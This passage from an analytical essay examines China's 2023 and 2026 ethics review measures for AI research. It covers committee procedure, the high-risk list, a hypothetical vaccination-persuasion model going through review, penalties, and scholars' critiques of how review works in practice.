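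It is also hard to decide how far committee members should be liable for their decisions. If approval is only an opinion, the researcher and the institution remain responsible for any harm, and members have little to lose by approving everything. But members have a reason to refuse anything unusual if they are liable for bad approvals and not for bad refusals. Zhao Jingwu leaves open whether legal liability can fix review that is only a formality. A workable rule might hold members responsible for procedural failures, such as hiding a conflict of interest or not reading the plan, and protect honest judgments that turn out badly. In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, Wang Shao similarly proposes tolerance for error at the design stage and proportionate responsibility when something later goes wrong.

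The strongest reason to treat some refusals as legal acts is freedom of research, which Article 47 of China's constitution protects. *Protecting Human Research Subjects in Taiwan* defends compulsory prior review under Taiwan's Human Subjects Research Act. It argues that the rule against prior censorship does not apply, because experimenting on people is not part of a researcher's freedom of speech, and that review exists to protect the participants. It also warns that rigid laws passed in haste could restrict research too much, when funders, journals and official guidance already impose overlapping standards.

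That defence applies only when there is a participant to protect. Under Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, review also covers work that does not directly involve people or laboratory animals but may pose ethical risks to, among other things, "public order". A committee could refuse a project because of what strangers might later do with the results, or because of its effect on social values. These grounds are much more open to dispute than the danger of an injection, so a researcher has a stronger claim to written reasons and an outside appeal. The researcher keeps that claim even when the committee's reasons are moral ones, if its refusal is enough to stop the work.

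## Ethics review of AI research under the 2023 and 2026 rules

Two sets of trial rules determine which AI projects in China need an ethics committee's approval. The 2023 Measures, in force since 1 December 2023, apply to all fields of science and technology. The 2026 AI Measures adapt them to AI, but the 2023 Measures still govern matters the newer rules do not cover, such as the minimum size of a committee.

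### Which projects need review

The 2023 Measures require review of research on people or laboratory animals, and of any other project that could pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Research on people includes work that uses only their personal data, so a team that trains a model on users' messages seems to need approval, while a team working on faster matrix multiplication probably does not.

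Each research team first assesses its own project's risks by a method that its committee has written, and applies for review if the project falls within the rules. This is a weak point, since a team that sees no problem in its own work may never apply.

The 2026 AI Measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, and they add human dignity to the list of what may be at risk. They also add two principles to the five in the 2022 Opinions: protecting privacy and security, and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy.

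Ethics review matters for AI research because China's main rules on generative AI do not cover such work. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, also from 2023, exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a powerful model and use it internally for years without being subject to the measures. The ethics rules have no such exemption, so a committee can examine a model before its release, or one the company never intends to release.

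### How a committee decides

The 2026 AI Measures still seem to require a committee only for ethically sensitive research, because the relevant article refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which sets that limit. Geopolitechs, however, describes the 2026 Measures as requiring everyone who develops AI to set up a committee. So does *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

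A committee must have at least seven members, as under the 2016 medical rules, and a similar mix of people, including an outsider. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. A committee for AI also needs experts in the technology and its applications. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to any decision, including a refusal. If only five attend, a three-to-two vote falls short of two-thirds, and the rules do not provide for a deadlock.

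The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but if they oppose it or disagree with each other, it goes to a full meeting. After approval the committee checks on the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

In 2023 the drafters gave algorithms one paragraph of criteria, about lawful data handling, fairness, transparency, reliability and control. The 2026 AI Measures expand this into six groups of questions:

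- Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable given the benefits?
- Are the training data and the design fair, and has the team guarded against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), such as software that pushes delivery riders too hard?
- Can the system cope with extreme conditions, and can its users control it and step in?
- Has the team disclosed what the system is for, how it works and what could go wrong?
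- Do logs make it possible to trace what happened at each stage?
- Does the team protect private data adequately?

Applicants must also describe the algorithm, the data sources, the testing methods and the product's expected users. The two texts differ on several procedural points.

| | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| If an institution has no suitable committee | It commissions another institution's committee | It commissions a service centre |
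| Decisions named | Approve, approve with changes, review again after changes, refuse | Approve, review again after changes, refuse |
| Appeal | To the same committee, with no time limit | To the same body within 3 working days; if the grounds are sufficient, a new decision within 7 |
| High-risk list | Seven activities in all fields | Three AI activities |
| Emergency review | 72 hours, including any expert re-review | 72 hours, with the first stage done in 36 if re-review follows |

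Applicants can still appeal a refusal only to the body that issued it, and they now have three working days to do so, which is very little time to answer a technical objection. Neither text provides for an independent appeal, which a binding refusal seems to warrant.

The main new institution in the 2026 rules is the service centre. Provincial authorities or ministries can set up centres within existing organisations, with full-time staff, to review projects for others and offer training and advice. A centre cannot carry out both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project. The 2023 Measures only encouraged institutions to explore the idea of such centres. A centre could help a start-up that cannot find seven suitable people for its own ethics committee, and it has no stake in the start-up's success. However, it may come to depend on fees from the companies it reviews.

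Sources give different dates for the 2026 AI Measures. The document is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued. SESEC gives 2 April, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced it on 3 April. Ten departments signed each set of measures, but the lists differ. SESEC's list for 2026 includes the economic planning commission, the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and algorithms. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the military's science committee signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The science ministry still guides ethics supervision as a whole, while the industry ministry leads on AI.

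### The high-risk list

Some projects need a second review by outside experts after the committee has approved them. The 2023 list has seven entries. Four concern new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to human reproductive cells and embryos, and brain implants. The other three deal with AI, and CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) gives them in English. They cover the development of:

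- "human-computer fusion systems" (人机融合系统) with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness";
- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy" for settings where safety or health is at risk.

The industry ministry's explanation of the 2026 AI Measures repeats the same three entries, so the list has not changed since 2023 despite rapid change in AI. The companion chatbot discussed earlier can certainly affect its users' emotions, but a committee could reasonably doubt that a chat window is a "fusion" of human and machine. If the committee reads the phrase narrowly, no outside expert will review the chatbot under that entry.

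The provincial authority or ministry that organises the re-review picks at least five experts, none of them from the committee that did the first review. They check whether the committee followed the rules and whether its assessment was reasonable, and two-thirds of all the experts must agree on a yes or no. The committee then bases its decision on their opinion. In a *Chinese Medical Ethics* article on putting the 2023 Measures into practice, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) present this re-review as a new model for handling larger ethical risks.

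When a government department sets up the panel, it is also harder to tell whether a refusal is an opinion or a legal act, because the panel looks much more like a public authority than a company's own committee does. A researcher who sued over its refusal would have a better case, although the department could reply that the panel only advised and that the company's committee made the decision.

### One project through the process

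Suppose a private company in Zhejiang wants to build a model that persuades people to get vaccinated. The model would choose arguments to suit each person, based on their past posts, and adjust its approach during the conversation. The project would need ethics review because it uses personal data, involves tests on volunteers, and could affect public order by changing many people's minds.

The team applies to the company's committee, which asks what the model infers about people and learns that it guesses their religion. The committee also asks whether users will know that they are talking to a machine and who is paying for it. It tells the team to remove the guess about religion, add a notice and come back for another review.

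The committee must also decide whether the model is on the high-risk list. The relevant entry sets no threshold, such as a number of users or a measured effect on opinion. The company has a reason to prefer that the model not be on the list, because being listed usually adds up to 30 days and brings in outside experts. In this case the committee decides that the model is on the list, and the company applies to the provincial authority. A company owned by the central government would apply to a ministry instead. The experts agree, the committee gives final approval, and the company registers the project on a national platform within 30 days. The committee then checks on the project at least every six months.

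A year later, a city government asks to use the model to win support for a waste incinerator. The technology is the same, but its use has changed from health advice to political persuasion. The company must report the change, and if the risk has changed substantially, the project goes through review and re-review again.

Under Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures, a project can skip the expert re-review if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and ethical compliance is a condition of that process. The industry ministry presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption could matter most for models that can influence opinion, because public services with that ability already have to file their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator.

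A drawback of the exemption is that filing concerns a service about to reach the public, whereas expert re-review takes place while the team can still change the design fairly easily. The article also leaves unclear how closely the other regulator must look at ethics. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to have an ethics review system, but checking that a company has a system is much less demanding than having five experts examine one of its projects. Geopolitechs adds that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement, so it would have to come from the filing rules.

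### Penalties

The 2023 Measures list several breaches, including starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and forging approval papers. Committee members can also be at fault, such as by neglecting their duties or helping an applicant cheat. The institution investigates first. If the institution itself or its head is under suspicion, a higher authority takes over. For a private company, this is usually the provincial science department.

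Neither text sets a penalty of its own. The 2026 AI Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. A company that misuses personal data faces fines under these laws whether or not it sought ethics approval. It is harder to punish a company that skips review but handles its data lawfully. The Science and Technology Progress Law is the most relevant because it covers breaches of research ethics, but several of its sanctions involve recovering or withholding public money, which a private company may not have. On 3 November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. A statute could make such a company easier to punish.

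### The rules measured against Zhao's framework

Zhao does not appear to have published anything on either set of rules, so the comparison here is an application of his ideas.

The rules come closest to Zhao's upstream stage. The 2026 AI Measures require applicants to explain the algorithm and its ethical risks in the same file, which fits his idea of a joint technical and ethical inquiry. The 2023 criteria are mostly conditions a project must meet, while the 2026 criteria are worded as questions about "whether" (是否) it does certain things. This change also suits his preference for procedures over detailed rules.

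The arrangement is also a clear case of state-regulated self-regulation, one of the three routes Zhao and Xie describe. Institutions run their own committees, register them within 30 days and report on their work by 31 March each year. The state maintains the high-risk list and organises the second review.

Ethics review is less well suited to the stages after development. Follow-up review lets a committee respond to new risks, but the committee has power only over the project and cannot regulate customers who misuse a finished product. Some local officials have nonetheless extended review to these later stages. In December 2024, the science bureau of Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, issued guidance that applies review to the management, supply and use of AI as well as its development. The guidance cites China's 2021 ethical norms for AI among its sources and takes these four categories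 from them, so norms that carry no penalties of their own now help determine who needs approval there.

The rules fall furthest short of Zhao's ideas in public participation. The outside member of a committee can be a professor from another university, and re-review only adds more experts. The rules reserve no seat for users, workers managed by algorithms, or parents. The 2026 AI Measures encourage public participation, but in an article on publicity and education that aims to raise the public's ethical awareness. Members of the public can report a breach, but only if they know about the project. The committee gives its reasons to the applicant and has no duty to publish them.

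The entry on public opinion raises a further difficulty. A persuasive model is an obvious example of the effects on agency that worry Zhao, but Chinese regulators also treat the power to mobilise opinion as a security matter. A committee might object to the vaccination model because it manipulates people, or because it could lead them to views the authorities dislike. Only the first objection is about protecting people's agency, and if the committee keeps its reasons private, outsiders cannot tell which objection it had.

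Zhao's warning about technological determinism applies to the expert panels, which must consider whether the committee took account of the needs of technological development and of conditions in China. A panel can read this as a requirement to be realistic, or as a hint that important technologies should go ahead. The second reading is more tempting because the ministry in charge of AI ethics is also responsible for growing the AI industry.

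### How review works in practice

Evidence on how committees handle AI is thin, and much of it comes from medicine. In Zhang Fan's *AI and Ethics* (2026), a set of expert interviews for China Science Daily, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says committees vary in ability. Members may know ethics but not the technology under review, and Liu wants committees without the right specialist to at least hire an independent adviser. He also warns that researchers may not follow an approved plan in practice. He was speaking about medical committees, which have had far longer to learn the work than those in software companies, so the newer ones are unlikely to do better. Zhao Jingwu similarly complains that review is often a formality.

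In its explanation of the 2026 AI Measures, the industry ministry concedes that companies face a lack of technical methods, incomplete standards and too few tools. The chapter on "services" is meant to help through shared datasets, auditing tools and support for small firms. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the ministry began a trial in May in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. The report mentions emotional dependence on AI among the risks behind the trial, so officials have noticed the companion chatbot problem even though the high-risk list does not clearly cover it. Beijing News reported that by late August the ministry was organising the work in several cities. Institutions' annual reports should show how many AI projects committees refuse or send back, and publishing the totals would be an easy way to find out whether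 review changes anything.

Ma Jie thinks the problem is more fundamental than a lack of skills. She argues that the framework of ethics review grew out of biomedical research and is too static for technologies that keep changing. Committees tend to reduce principles to a checklist. Her best example is data with the names removed. Under the current approach, a company that has processed the data once is largely free of further duties, although a later buyer may combine them with other records and work out who the people are. A committee that approved the original dataset would not have assessed the combined one.

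Ma's argument is theoretical and includes no survey of committees. It is also somewhat unfair to the 2023 Measures, which require yearly checks and a new review when risks change. But those checks cover only one project and the plan its team submitted. They would not catch the re-identified data if the buyer's work was a separate project, and they do not lead a committee to revise its own principles. She wants monitoring that triggers a new review when warning signs appear, and a record of how the committee weighed its principles, so that later reviewers can correct it.

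She would also consider public attitudes, and cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save. The answers varied greatly between cultures, which supports her view that no single ranking of values will suit everyone. But an online quiz is a poor substitute for the kind of participation Zhao has in mind, because respondents don't have to listen to one another or give reasons.

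Officials and scholars were still making similar complaints when the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, the first national academic body in the field, held its founding meeting in Shanghai on 27 and 28 November 2026. Science and Technology Daily reported that Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the meeting that the field had plenty of consensus but too little action. She argued that technology was changing faster than the rules and that principles lacked concrete measures. She proposed that markets, society and citizens share the work of governance while the government concentrates on what nobody should be allowed to do. This would give citizens a larger role than either set of measures does.
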